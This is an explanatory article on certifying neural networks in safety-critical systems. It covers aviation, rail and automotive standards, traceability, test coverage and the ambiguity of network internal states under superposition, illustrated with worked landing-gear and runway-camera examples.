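# Neural networks in safety-critical systems: transparency, unambiguous system states and certification

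## What is safety certification, and what changes when a component is learned?

Safety certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or another assessor, that a product meets the safety requirements that apply to it. Aircraft, trains, cars, nuclear reactors and medical devices all undergo some version of it, because their failures can kill people. The finding rests on evidence that others can check, and the methods for producing that evidence were developed for equipment, including software, that engineers design part by part. But engineers choose only the general form of a neural network. An automatic procedure called training then uses a collection of examples to set the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. These networks are good at tasks such as recognising objects in camera images, and manufacturers want to use them in vehicles, aircraft and medical equipment. It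 is still disputed how an authority can certify such a component, and how much of its inner working anyone must understand first.

### Who certifies, and how strictly

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) develops the common rules, while national authorities certify individual aircraft and license pilots, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the riskier medical devices before they go on sale. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, but in Europe an authority must approve a new model of car or train.

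Authorities demand more evidence for a flight control computer than for a reading lamp. Developers list the aircraft's functions and assess how bad a failure of each could be. The severity determines the assurance level, which is the rigour they must apply. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, matches five levels to five classes of hazard: A for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for failures that have no effect on safety. Industrial equipment has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, but the order is the reverse of aviation's, so D is the strictest.

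The level also depends on the aircraft. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system that could cause a loss of control in a small drone, whereas a system that could do so in an airliner would need a much stricter level.

A high level gives confidence in the work, but for software this confidence is never expressed as a number. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick, but they do not estimate how often a program will contain a design error. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, the report of a joint project of aerospace companies, the FAA and NASA, point out that aviation safety assessments treat software in purely qualitative terms. The implicit assumption is that development at the right level makes a dangerous design error unlikely enough to leave out of the calculations. A trained network fits this scheme badly because it usually has a measurable error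 rate even on its developers' test data.

### Requirements, tests and the safety case

Suppose an airliner must never retract its landing gear while standing on the ground. Engineers turn this into a requirement on the gear system, and then into a requirement that its software ignore any command to retract while sensors detect weight on the wheels. A programmer writes the code that does this, and testers write tests for it. Traceability is the documented link that lets an assessor follow the whole chain from the requirement to the code and tests, and from any piece of code back to the requirement it implements.

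Going forwards, the assessor can confirm that everything required is present, and going backwards, they can look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. Such code might produce unintended behaviour, perhaps in a rare situation that the tests missed. Redman and colleagues call the combination of requirement-based checking and a visible internal structure the foundation of the present system, because it supports the claims that the software does what it should and that it does nothing else.

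A developer may gather all this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British military standard quoted by Kurd and Kelly in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* called for a "reasoned justification based on objective evidence". The two parts of such a justification are test results and analysis of the design, and Kurd and Kelly hold that a highly critical use needs both. Analysing ordinary software is laborious but possible, because the program text fully describes the behaviour.

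US airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function "under all foreseeable operating conditions". For a function that relies on cameras, those conditions have no obvious limit. Redman and colleagues mention rain, icing, dust, changing light, odd viewing angles and a scratched lens. The car industry's response is the operational design domain, the declared conditions under which a system is meant to work. These include geography, road type, speed, weather and local law, and the vehicle may drive itself only within them. In European aviation, the term applies only to the learned component, and the aircraft system around it has its own operational domain. For instance, an aircraft system might operate day and night while the network inside it is meant only for daylight. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint,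 proposes a working method for this distinction.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each node in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the results (often with a further constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a simple function. A common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The result, called the node's activation, becomes an input to the following layer. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for each possible label for the image.

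Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example of a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, two hidden layers of two nodes each, and two outputs. The table shows its computation step by step for the inputs 2 and 1.

| Node | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 3 |
| z₂ | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 1 |
| z₃ | max(0, z₁ + 3z₂) | 6 |
| z₄ | max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂) | 0 (the sum is −1) |
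| y₁ | z₃ | 6 |
| y₂ | −2z₃ − z₄ | −12 |

If y₁ and y₂ were the scores for two labels, the first label would win.

In a real network, training sets the weights, which usually start at random values. The training program feeds in an example whose correct answer is known, and a "loss function" measures how far the output is from that answer. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this many times over all the training examples. Developers hold back some examples and use them afterwards to measure generalisation, which is how well the model performs on inputs it was not trained on. People decide how many layers the network has, which data to use and when to stop training, but they do not choose the individual weights.

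Traceability breaks down when a component is learned. In the landing-gear example, a person could derive each lower requirement from the one above and explain the step. No one can do this for a network that recognises pedestrians, partly because no one can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. The training examples serve as the specification instead, but Redman and colleagues judge them inadequate because the set may be incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the component will meet. The FAA also observes that the network's implementation consists of thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, none of which an engineer can trace to a higher requirement. An assessor therefore has to examine the data and the training as well as the code. EASA's 2026 paper on its approach to artificial intelligence likewise treats a model's behaviour as inseparable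 from the data and learning process behind it, and the agency has proposed new specifications for AI in aviation.

Learning alone does not make a component hard to certify. Redman and colleagues describe a flight control system in which machine learning helps to tune the feedback settings of a conventional controller. Like a neural network's weights, these settings are not chosen by hand, but engineers can still check the controller's stability with their established methods because each setting has a known place in a design they understand.

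### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Most proposals for safety-critical use concern a frozen model, a trained network whose weights no longer change in operation. The FAA calls this "learned AI" and contrasts it with "learning AI", which keeps adjusting itself in operation. A developer can test a frozen model before release and keep an exact record of the version that is flying. The developer can also collect data in service, retrain the model on the ground and release an update, provided the new version also goes through safety assurance.

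A model that keeps learning has no final version to assess. The evidence would have to cover the learning process, including the possibility that the model learns something false and performs worse. Two aircraft of the same type might behave differently, which would complicate pilot training. Redman and colleagues concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to frozen models, and the FAA still classes systems that learn in operation as a research topic.

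A frozen model is normally deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The FAA's roadmap describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic" but a few pages later mentions the "stochastic nature of AI". Chance does play a part in training, where the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Some systems also deliberately draw random numbers when they produce an output, and some parallel hardware can round a sum differently from one run to the next, but designers can remove both effects. Repeatability does not depend on understanding the network, although Redman and colleagues doubt whether claims of repeatability deserve trust when engineers do not fully understand the internal states. The small network above turns 2 and 1 into 6 and −12 even if nobody knows what its weights mean.

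The difficulty lies with inputs that nobody has tried. For the small network, one argument covers all of them, even though there are infinitely many. The rule max(0, …) never gives a negative number, so y₁ cannot fall below zero, y₂ cannot rise above it, and the second label can never outscore the first. No one can see such a fact by eye in a network with thousands of weights, and trying every input is not feasible. Even a tiny greyscale image, 28 pixels by 28 with 256 shades, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms. Nor can a tester safely assume that similar inputs give similar outputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light for which changing one pixel turned the classification to green, though they concede that the example is arguably artificial. Still, a camera on a moving car hardly ever delivers exactly the same image twice, so repeatability on identical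 inputs gives little assurance by itself.

### Three meanings of "state"

Safety engineering commonly requires clear system states, but the word "state" has several uses. Redman and colleagues use it for the information a model receives from its environment, the numbers inside the model, and the safe condition into which a backup system steers an aircraft.

A machine state is the condition or mode of the equipment, such as "gear locked down" or "autopilot holding altitude". Engineers can list these states beforehand and define what causes a change from one to another. The FAA stresses, from long experience with automation, that pilots need a solid understanding of its modes and malfunctions.

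The estimated state of the surroundings is a system's description of the world outside it, such as "pedestrian ahead". This estimate can be clear but wrong, and it can be wrong even when all the equipment is working as designed.

A network's internal state is the set of its activations while it processes one input. In the worked example, it consists of the numbers 3, 1, 6 and 0. An engineer can record these numbers exactly, but there is no predefined list of what each one means.

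A car can be in a definite machine state, with the cruise control on and the brakes released, while its neural network wrongly estimates that the road is clear, based on activations that no one can interpret. Conventional software can still control which modes the car has and when it may switch between them. A requirement for unambiguous system states is therefore quite easy to meet if it covers only these modes, but very hard if it also covers the network's estimates and the activations behind them.

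### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Cima and colleagues found that "explainability" and "interpretability" have different and sometimes conflicting meanings across authors and fields. Redman and colleagues treat interpretability and "explainable AI" as the same thing.

The term "transparency" is best reserved for the availability of the information needed to understand what a system does, why, and within what limits. EASA's 2026 paper lists intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, and identifies users, organisations and authorities as those who need to know them. A full list of a network's weights would add little to this information, much of which is ordinary documentation that a manufacturer can supply or withhold, as with any other product.

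Explainability is the ability to tell people how a result was produced. During development, engineers and assessors need explanations to find faults and to judge whether a model relies on sensible features of its input. In operation, a pilot or a doctor needs an explanation brief enough to act on. Interpretability, in the usage that Kwiatkowska and Zhang report as the usual one, concerns how the model itself works. A short list of decision rules is interpretable even if its owner keeps it secret, though a secret list is not transparent. A program that highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output offers a kind of explanation, but the network's calculation remains as hard to follow as before.

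Certifiers were working on these problems well before deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, became widespread. Around 2000, the ship classification society Lloyd's Register and Aston University developed guidelines for assessing neural networks. Nabney, Paven and colleagues tried them out on two applications in *Practical assessment of neural network applications*. A few years later, Kurd and Kelly, who cite a 2001 review for the UK Health and Safety Executive, reported that networks in medicine, industrial control and defence were still limited to advisory roles because no one had made a convincing safety argument for anything more.

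## What must be clear and unambiguous in a conventional certified system?

Certification rules require clarity in both cockpit indications, such as the lights beside the landing-gear lever, and the code that controls them, often using the same wording for both. Pilots need clear indications to know what the aircraft is doing in time to act, while developers and assessors need clear code to check the software against its requirements.

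### What the crew must be able to tell

The main US rule for cockpit equipment is *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, section 25.1302 of the airworthiness standards for large aeroplanes in the Code of Federal Regulations. The manufacturer must show that trained crew members can safely perform every task involved in the equipment's intended function. Controls and information must be "clear and unambiguous", precise enough for the task and usable as quickly and as often as the task demands. If safety depends on it, the crew must be able to tell what effect their actions have had. The equipment's "operationally-relevant behavior" must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the design must let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage their mistakes. EASA's version, CS 25.1302, is nearly identical, but it assumes that the crew act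 in good faith, whereas the American text excludes reckless and malicious acts from the requirement about mistakes.

The rule is a response to accidents. The FAA notice that introduced it, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), reported that crew performance and error had been significant factors in most accidents to large aeroplanes. It listed ordinary errors such as mistyping, omitting a step or making a mistaken decision. Crews catch most of these, but poor design can make an error more likely or harder to notice. EASA admits that some such designs were accepted in the past on the argument that training or procedures would make up for them.

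A knob that sets different quantities in different modes is an obvious risk. On early Airbus A320s, one knob set either the angle or the rate of descent. The panel showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a rate of 3,300 feet a minute. Both displays were accurate, but a busy pilot could easily mistake one for the other. In 1992 an A320 descending at roughly that rate hit a mountain near Strasbourg, and French investigators considered confusion between the two modes a possible explanation.

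To show compliance, an applicant first relates each control, display and system behaviour that the crew will deal with to the crew's tasks. Under FAA guidance issued with the rule, the applicant then judges how novel each feature is, how complex it looks to a pilot and how closely it depends on other systems. A new, complex feature gets more scrutiny than a new, simple one. The applicant next draws up a matrix that pairs every feature and requirement with a means of showing compliance. An evaluation earns "certification credit" if the FAA agrees beforehand that it will count.

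The aircraft maker Cessna approved of the rule's content but objected that authorities had little experience with such "highly subjective criteria" and that their offices would disagree. The FAA replied that disagreements came from having no criteria. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, commented that very few applicants had truly complied with the European rule, which EASA had adopted several years earlier. Cessna's concern about subjectivity was reasonable, because nobody can measure ambiguity as they measure a voltage. A finding that a display is unambiguous is a judgement about how trained people will read it, and applicants support that judgement with evaluations agreed in advance.

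The rule also covers only behaviour that matters to the crew's work and gives them no right to see how a computer arrived at its output. Pilots have never needed to read an autopilot's code. If a manufacturer put a neural network into a cockpit system, section 25.1302 would apply in the same way, and the manufacturer would have to show that pilots can foresee what the system will do and intervene when necessary.

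### The duty to warn

Section 25.1309, the general safety rule for aircraft systems, also covers warnings. According to the FAA guidance, its paragraph (c) requires the aircraft to warn of unsafe operation and enable the crew to take corrective action, and requires its systems to minimise crew errors that would create further hazards. Without this duty to warn, a display could be easy to read and still omit information the crew needed.

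A warning is possible only if some part of the aircraft detects the problem. In 2024 the FAA revised section 25.1309 largely because of latent failures, which nothing detects or announces when they occur. *System Safety Assessments* (FAA, 2024) explains that the earlier rules could allow an aeroplane to be certified with a hidden failure that needed only one more failure to cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such pairs of failures where either could stay hidden for more than one flight. They must also include the necessary maintenance tasks in the aeroplane's airworthiness limitations, so that mechanics check for failures the crew cannot see.

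### Two sensors and four readings

Landing gear is a simple example of a system with a fully defined set of states. Suppose each leg has two sensors. The "up" sensor reads 1 when the leg locks in the raised position, and the "down" sensor reads 1 when it locks in the lowered position. Each sensor otherwise reads 0. A designer could give the four combinations of readings the meanings and lights in this table.

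| Up sensor | Down sensor | Meaning | Cockpit light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Up | None |
| 0 | 1 | Down | Green |
| 0 | 0 | In transit | Red |
| 1 | 1 | Fault | Amber |

The table is complete because it covers all four combinations of two sensors with two possible values each. It is also unambiguous because each combination has exactly one meaning. A leg cannot lock in both positions at once, so the reading in the last row means that at least one sensor, or its wiring, is faulty. An engineer still has to decide what the software will do when that reading occurs.

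EN 50716, the rail software standard from the European committee for electrotechnical standards (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023), requires developers to make such decisions explicitly. The description of each interface must cover every value its data type allows, including values the software never uses. Developers must identify any forbidden values and specify what happens when a value passes its limit. The requirements must also set out all relevant modes of operation and how the equipment behaves when it fails. For safety-related software, the standard highly recommends truth tables, like the one above, and state diagrams, which show every state of a system and every permitted change between states. These provisions come close to a general requirement for unambiguous system states, though only for machine states.

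In this table, the reading 0, 0 fits both a leg that is moving normally and one that has jammed halfway. The designer would therefore add a time limit, after which the software stops reporting "in transit" and reports a fault.

The other problem, a hidden failure, is harder to remove. If the down sensor sticks at 1 while the aircraft is parked, nobody notices, because the gear is down and the reading is correct. If the leg retracts fully after take-off, the reading changes to 1, 1 and the amber light comes on. But if the leg jams on its way up, the sensors read 0, 1 and the pilots see a green light for a leg that is not locked. Together, the two failures produce a state that is clearly defined but wrong. A designer can make this less likely by adding a second pair of sensors or by having the software compare the reading with the position of the gear lever.

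### From a requirement to a light

Two documents describe how developers of civil aircraft turn such a table into a working system. ARP4754B (SAE International, 2023) covers the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C (RTCA, 2011) covers the software. The FAA and EASA accept DO-178C as one way to comply with their rules, but neither document is law. An applicant may propose another way to comply, though few do.

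The fault row illustrates the whole process. Under ARP4754B, engineers would first write a requirement for the gear system, perhaps that it must alert the crew whenever it cannot determine the position of a leg. They would then validate the requirement by checking that it is correct and that the set of requirements it belongs to is complete. Validation comes before checking whether the finished product meets the requirement, because a product can meet a requirement that is itself wrong.

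The next step is to write a requirement for the software. "The software shall handle inconsistent readings appropriately" is too vague. One programmer might keep the last valid position, another might report a fault, and a tester would not know which result to expect. DO-178C requires each software requirement to be accurate, unambiguous and detailed enough to work from. A better version would be "When both sensors of a leg read 1, the software shall report a fault for that leg and turn on its amber light."

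A programmer can implement this in one or two lines of code that set the position to "fault" if both readings are 1. A tester, working from the requirement, sets both inputs to 1 and checks that the software reports a fault, the amber light comes on and the green light stays off. The pilots see the amber light and turn to the checklist for it. The evaluations under section 25.1302 assess whether they understand the light correctly.

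Each item refers to the one it came from, so an assessor can trace the chain in both directions. Suppose one line of code makes the software report "down" whenever a certain maintenance switch is on, and no requirement mentions the switch. An engineer may have added the line for a workshop test and never removed it. Every test of the four table rows would pass with the switch off, but a mechanic who left it on could send an aircraft out with a false green light. An assessor can find such a line by tracing back from the code, because the line has no requirement behind it.

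Some requirements do not trace to a higher-level requirement. For example, the system requirement alone does not determine the time limit for "in transit", so somebody had to choose the number of seconds. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement and requires developers to pass it back to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, since a software team may not realise how its choice will affect the aircraft. Traceability therefore means that somebody has written down and reviewed each decision, not that every detail follows logically from the top-level requirements.

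### What structural coverage adds

Tests based only on the requirements can leave parts of the code unexecuted. Structural coverage measures how much of the program's structure the tests have exercised. If the tester had tried only the first three rows of the gear table, the line that reports a fault would never have run, and a coverage tool would mark it. The developers would then have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. DO-178C requires them to remove code that has no purpose. Code that is deliberately switched off in a given aircraft can stay in the program, but the developers must justify it and show that it cannot run by accident.

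DO-178C requires more test coverage as the assurance level rises. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

In the gear software, the decision that reports "up" has two conditions, that the up sensor reads 1 and that the down sensor reads 0. If the programmer typed "or" instead of the required "and", the readings 1, 0 and 0, 1 would still give the right answers. These two readings make the decision both true and false, so they satisfy level B for this decision. But the readings 0, 0 and 1, 1 would both wrongly produce "up". To meet the level A criterion, the tester would have to use both of these readings, which would reveal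 the mistake.

With only two sensors, a tester would try all four combinations anyway, so MC/DC is more useful for larger decisions. A decision with 20 independent conditions has 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, but MC/DC can need as few as 21 tests. The criterion works because a programmer has divided the behaviour into branches. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl et al., 2017) points out that on a neural network, MC/DC becomes either trivial to satisfy or unmanageable, depending on the kind of node.

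Coverage cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer had left out the fault row, tests could exercise every remaining line and the coverage tool would report 100 per cent. Only a test or review based on the requirement would find the gap, so the standards require both coverage and requirements-based evidence.

### The same demands on rails and roads

Under CENELEC's rules, rail software requirements must be "complete, clear, precise, unequivocal, verifiable, maintainable and feasible". They must also be understandable to the people who will work with them throughout the software's life. Traceability is highly recommended at SIL 1 and 2 and mandatory at SIL 3 and 4. Test coverage targets rise with the level, and where a test is impracticable, developers must show by another technique, such as static analysis, that the code is correct.

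The rail standard addresses human understanding more directly than the aviation rules do. It requires a design method that facilitates "human comprehension" and highly recommends programs that are easy to analyse. CENELEC describes these as having small components, few possible paths through each component, and as simple a relation between input and output as possible. Clear requirements and readable code make faults rarer and easier to find, but CENELEC concedes that nobody yet knows how to prove that a fairly complex program contains no faults.

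Carmakers work with ISO 26262, whose Part 6 covers software. It has the same basic structure, in which developers refine a full specification step by step and verify each step against the one before. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how much of the first edition would still work if a component were learned. They counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply to individual units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects them. Assuming that programmers would still write the architecture by hand, they sorted the 34 unit-level techniques by whether developers could use them unchanged on a learned unit, could adapt them or could not use them.

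About 40 per cent fell into the last group, which would be about 14 of the 34. Many of the techniques that carry over treat the unit as a closed box. For instance, a tester can try values at the edge of a permitted range without knowing how the unit works. Fault injection also carries over, since an engineer can break a network's connections or alter its weights and observe the result. A walk-through, in which colleagues go through a design or program together, would need adaptation because they can follow little of a neural network. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no counterpart in a network.

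The 40 per cent figure is easy to misread because, as Salay and colleagues note, many of the techniques assume languages such as C or Java, so some would also fail for programs in other well-established styles of programming. Losing a rule about variable names does no harm in itself to a system that has none, but it removes something that helped human readers notice mistakes. More worryingly, most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over unchanged in their results belong to the lower integrity levels, where less is at stake.

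They propose that the standard state the intent behind each technique, so that developers of learned components could satisfy it by other means. They think the standard could require conventional programming for functions that engineers can specify fully. Engineers cannot fully specify how to recognise a pedestrian, but they can specify some constraints. If no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, for example, a height check can reject some false detections. They also advise against "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a system has no stable parts for an assessor to examine separately, and retraining may change how the network divides the task internally. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapts each requirement in Part 6 to learned components and proposes additions to fill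 gaps.

### What the current editions contain on artificial intelligence

DO-178C has no method for learned components, and ISO 26262 has little on them, so aviation and automotive standards bodies are covering them in separate documents. The industrial and rail standards do mention artificial intelligence, and people often describe them as forbidding it.

The basic standard for industry in general is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Part 3 covers software. The second edition (IEC, 2010), which replaced the 1998 text, lists artificial intelligence fault correction as a design technique, meaning the use of an AI program to choose a response when something has gone wrong. The standard makes no recommendation on this technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL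 2, 3 and 4.

Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, conclude that IEC 61508 does not apply to the verification of neural-network control software because it does not recommend AI. The entry does not support so broad a conclusion. It concerns fault correction, which a network that recognises objects does not perform, and "not recommended" still allows a developer to use AI with a good justification. Their practical conclusion is easier to defend on other grounds, because the standard also requires traceable design and analysable code, which are hard to achieve with a trained network.

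A third edition is close to publication. In June 2026 the IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for formal approval, with the 2010 edition still the published one. The draft uses three classes of software technology from a separate ISO and IEC report on AI and functional safety. Developers can assess class I with existing safety standards. Those standards are not sufficient for class II, but other suitable methods are available. No sufficient set of methods is known for class III. The draft scope of Part 1 includes class I, and also class II if the developer meets the additional requirements of a newer specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Developers would then have to determine which class a particular network belongs to, and the old entry on fault correction would matter much less.

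The rail standard is stricter on paper. Its table of architectural techniques has an entry for artificial intelligence and machine learning in general, and marks it "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For software below SIL 1, the table makes no recommendation either way. Here too, developers may still use a technique marked "not recommended", but they must write down their reasons in the quality assurance plan or a related document, and would then have to persuade an assessor.

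CENELEC explains its reasons in an annex. Machine learning is useful where engineers cannot fully specify a function with truth tables and Boolean logic. For example, they could not write the landing-gear table if a network had to judge from a camera image whether the gear was down. Training data would have to replace the table, and CENELEC doubts that anyone can yet be confident that such data are complete and accurate enough. It also points out that nobody can see or analyse the structure of the trained software, that it is difficult to check whether a network has learned the right function, and that small changes to an image can change the result completely. The ordinary software around the network, including the program that trains it, can and should still follow the standard.

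In April 2026, the committee circulated a draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), which gives more guidance on AI, including generative AI tools that help people write software, but introduces no new technical requirements. One aim of the project, according to its outline, CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), is to acknowledge explicitly that AI has potential uses in areas that are not safety-critical.

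### Transparency as an assumption

These standards presuppose transparency rather than making it a requirement in its own right, and none of the requirements quoted above contains the word. An assessor can trace a requirement to a line of code only if a person can state what the line means, and colleagues can review a program only if they can read it. Cheng and colleagues treat traceability from requirements to code as the way existing standards secure an understandable implementation. Readable code could be taken for granted when these standards were written, because people wrote code for other people to maintain.

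The assumption has exceptions even in conventional software. Manufacturers often buy components that others developed for another purpose and that lack the documents a safety standard would demand. CENELEC permits such pre-existing software at every level. The developer must document the component's required functions, its interfaces and the assumptions about its environment, and must include it in the validation of the whole system. At SIL 3 and 4, the developer must also analyse the component's possible failures and their consequences, and have a way to detect those failures and protect the system from them. Statistical evidence may form part of the validation.

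## Why can the internal state of a trained network not be read like a program's?

In the landing-gear software, a variable named "position" might hold the value "fault". A programmer chose the name and the permitted values before the program ran, and a requirement states when the value must be "fault". Anyone who pauses the program can read the variable and know what condition the software has assigned the gear. An engineer can also pause a neural network and print every activation, but has no list of what the numbers mean.

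### No requirement behind a weight

A trained network has no list of what its internal values mean, because training adjusts the weights only to reduce the error, whether or not the new values correspond to anything a person would recognise. Redman and colleagues point out that even a complete list of the weights and activations would not describe the intended behaviour.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, agree with the FAA in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this limits traceability. The SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting the joint American and European standard for machine learning in aviation says the same in a presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

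Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics maker, called the traceability objectives irrelevant to neural networks, because neither the weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that anyone could trace to a specific requirement. People write the code that runs a network, but it mostly multiplies and adds, and much the same program could run a pedestrian detector or an engine monitor. An assessor could trace every line to the requirement "calculate the network's output" without learning anything about what the network does.

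Reviewers can find unintended behaviour in a conventional program by looking for code that no requirement calls for, such as the forgotten line about the maintenance switch in the gear software. This method does not work on a trained network, because none of its weights can be traced to a requirement.

Two networks can behave identically and still have different internal values. In the small network worked through earlier, the node z₁ has the value 3 when the inputs are 2 and 1. If an engineer doubles the two weights that feed z₁ and halves the two that carry its value onwards, z₁ becomes 6, but both outputs stay the same for all inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a more drastic version for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language models. An engineer can scramble the whole list, which may change every number in it, and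 adjust the next set of weights to undo the scrambling, so that the model behaves as before.

Cheng and colleagues suggested assigning meanings to neurons after training. Developers would trace each neuron (or node) to a feature, the input condition that activates it, instead of tracing requirements to code. Cheng and colleagues found that the techniques available in 2017 could only partly do this. Even with better techniques, it would be difficult because many neurons respond to more than one condition.

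### Neurons with several meanings

A feature is roughly a property of the input that a network's activations represent, such as a curved edge or a dog's snout. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without fully committing to any. The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron. Neuroscientists call the equivalent in the brain a "grandmother cell", a neuron that would respond only to one's grandmother. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that a human neuron famous for responding to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. The more plausible theory is distributed representation, in which a combination of active neurons represents each concept and each neuron takes part in several combinations.

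Artificial networks mix the two arrangements. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, contain many neurons that clearly detect curves. Other neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. The activations of a layer with two neurons are a pair of numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, with each feature as a direction. Features do not interfere with each other if their directions are at right angles, but only two directions on the sheet can be, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. In a layer with many neurons, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a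 network can store many more features than it has neurons if it can tolerate a little interference.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two neurons and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. The networks stored more features than they had neurons only when the features were rare.

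They warned that it was very unclear how far these findings applied to real networks. By 2026, Ivanitskiy and colleagues thought there was ample evidence for superposition in ordinary trained networks. In one of their examples, the numerical representation of the word "tie" was a mixture of components, the strongest of which relate to clothing and to competition records.

### Three features in two neurons

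Suppose a network processes images from a runway camera, and one of its layers must represent three features, "aircraft", "vehicle" and "person", with two neurons. Training might produce the directions (1, 0) for an aircraft, (−0.5, 0.87) for a vehicle and (−0.5, −0.87) for a person, which are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. When several features are present, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for those features.

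The next layer can read the state by calculating a score for each feature. It multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. The table gives the rounded scores.

| On the runway | State of the two neurons | Aircraft score | Vehicle score | Person score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
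| Aircraft | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aircraft and vehicle | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Aircraft and person | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Vehicle and person | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the reading is perfect. With two, each halves the other's score, but the scores still identify the right pair. With all three, the directions cancel and the state is (0, 0), the same as for an empty runway. No later layer that depends on these two neurons can correct the mistake, because it receives the same numbers in both cases.

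Other states are ambiguous too. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions to represent red, green and blue, and show that a dark red and a medium salmon produce identical activations. In the runway network, an aircraft registered at one-third strength, perhaps a faint shape in mist, would give about (0.33, 0). An aircraft at full strength, together with a vehicle and a person at two-thirds strength, would give the same state, because adding equal amounts of all three features never changes the activations. If at most two features are ever present, each state has only one possible reading.

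This usually causes few errors because features rarely occur together. If each of the three appeared independently in one image out of a hundred, all three would appear together in one image out of a million. An error on that image would hardly affect the average error that training minimises, whereas dropping a feature would cause errors in one image out of a hundred. A test set of 10,000 images would probably not include an image with all three.

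Certifiers cannot easily dismiss the rare case, because a camera that takes ten images a second produces a million in about 28 hours. The assumption of independence also fails where it matters most, because a disabled aircraft on a runway attracts fire engines and rescue workers. Airworthiness rules require equipment to work in all foreseeable operating conditions, including this one. The landing-gear table also contained an ambiguous reading, since 0, 0 could mean a moving leg or a jammed one. The designer could see this in the table and add a time limit, but nobody writes such a table for a trained network.

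Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so two features normally interfere much less than in this example. Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculated how many features can be present at once before a simple read-out fails, assuming that each feature is either on or off and that the directions are well spread out. The limit for random combinations is of the order of the number of neurons divided by the logarithm of the number of features. If the read-out must work for every combination, the limit is of the order of the square root of the number of neurons. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, these limits are about 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly reports that a single linear read-out that works for every combination needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of features present.

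A network can therefore work for nearly all combinations of features but fail on a few that nobody has identified. To apply the stricter limit to a real network, an engineer would first need to recover its features and their directions, and the decoding tools for doing so are still under development.

### One behaviour, several explanations

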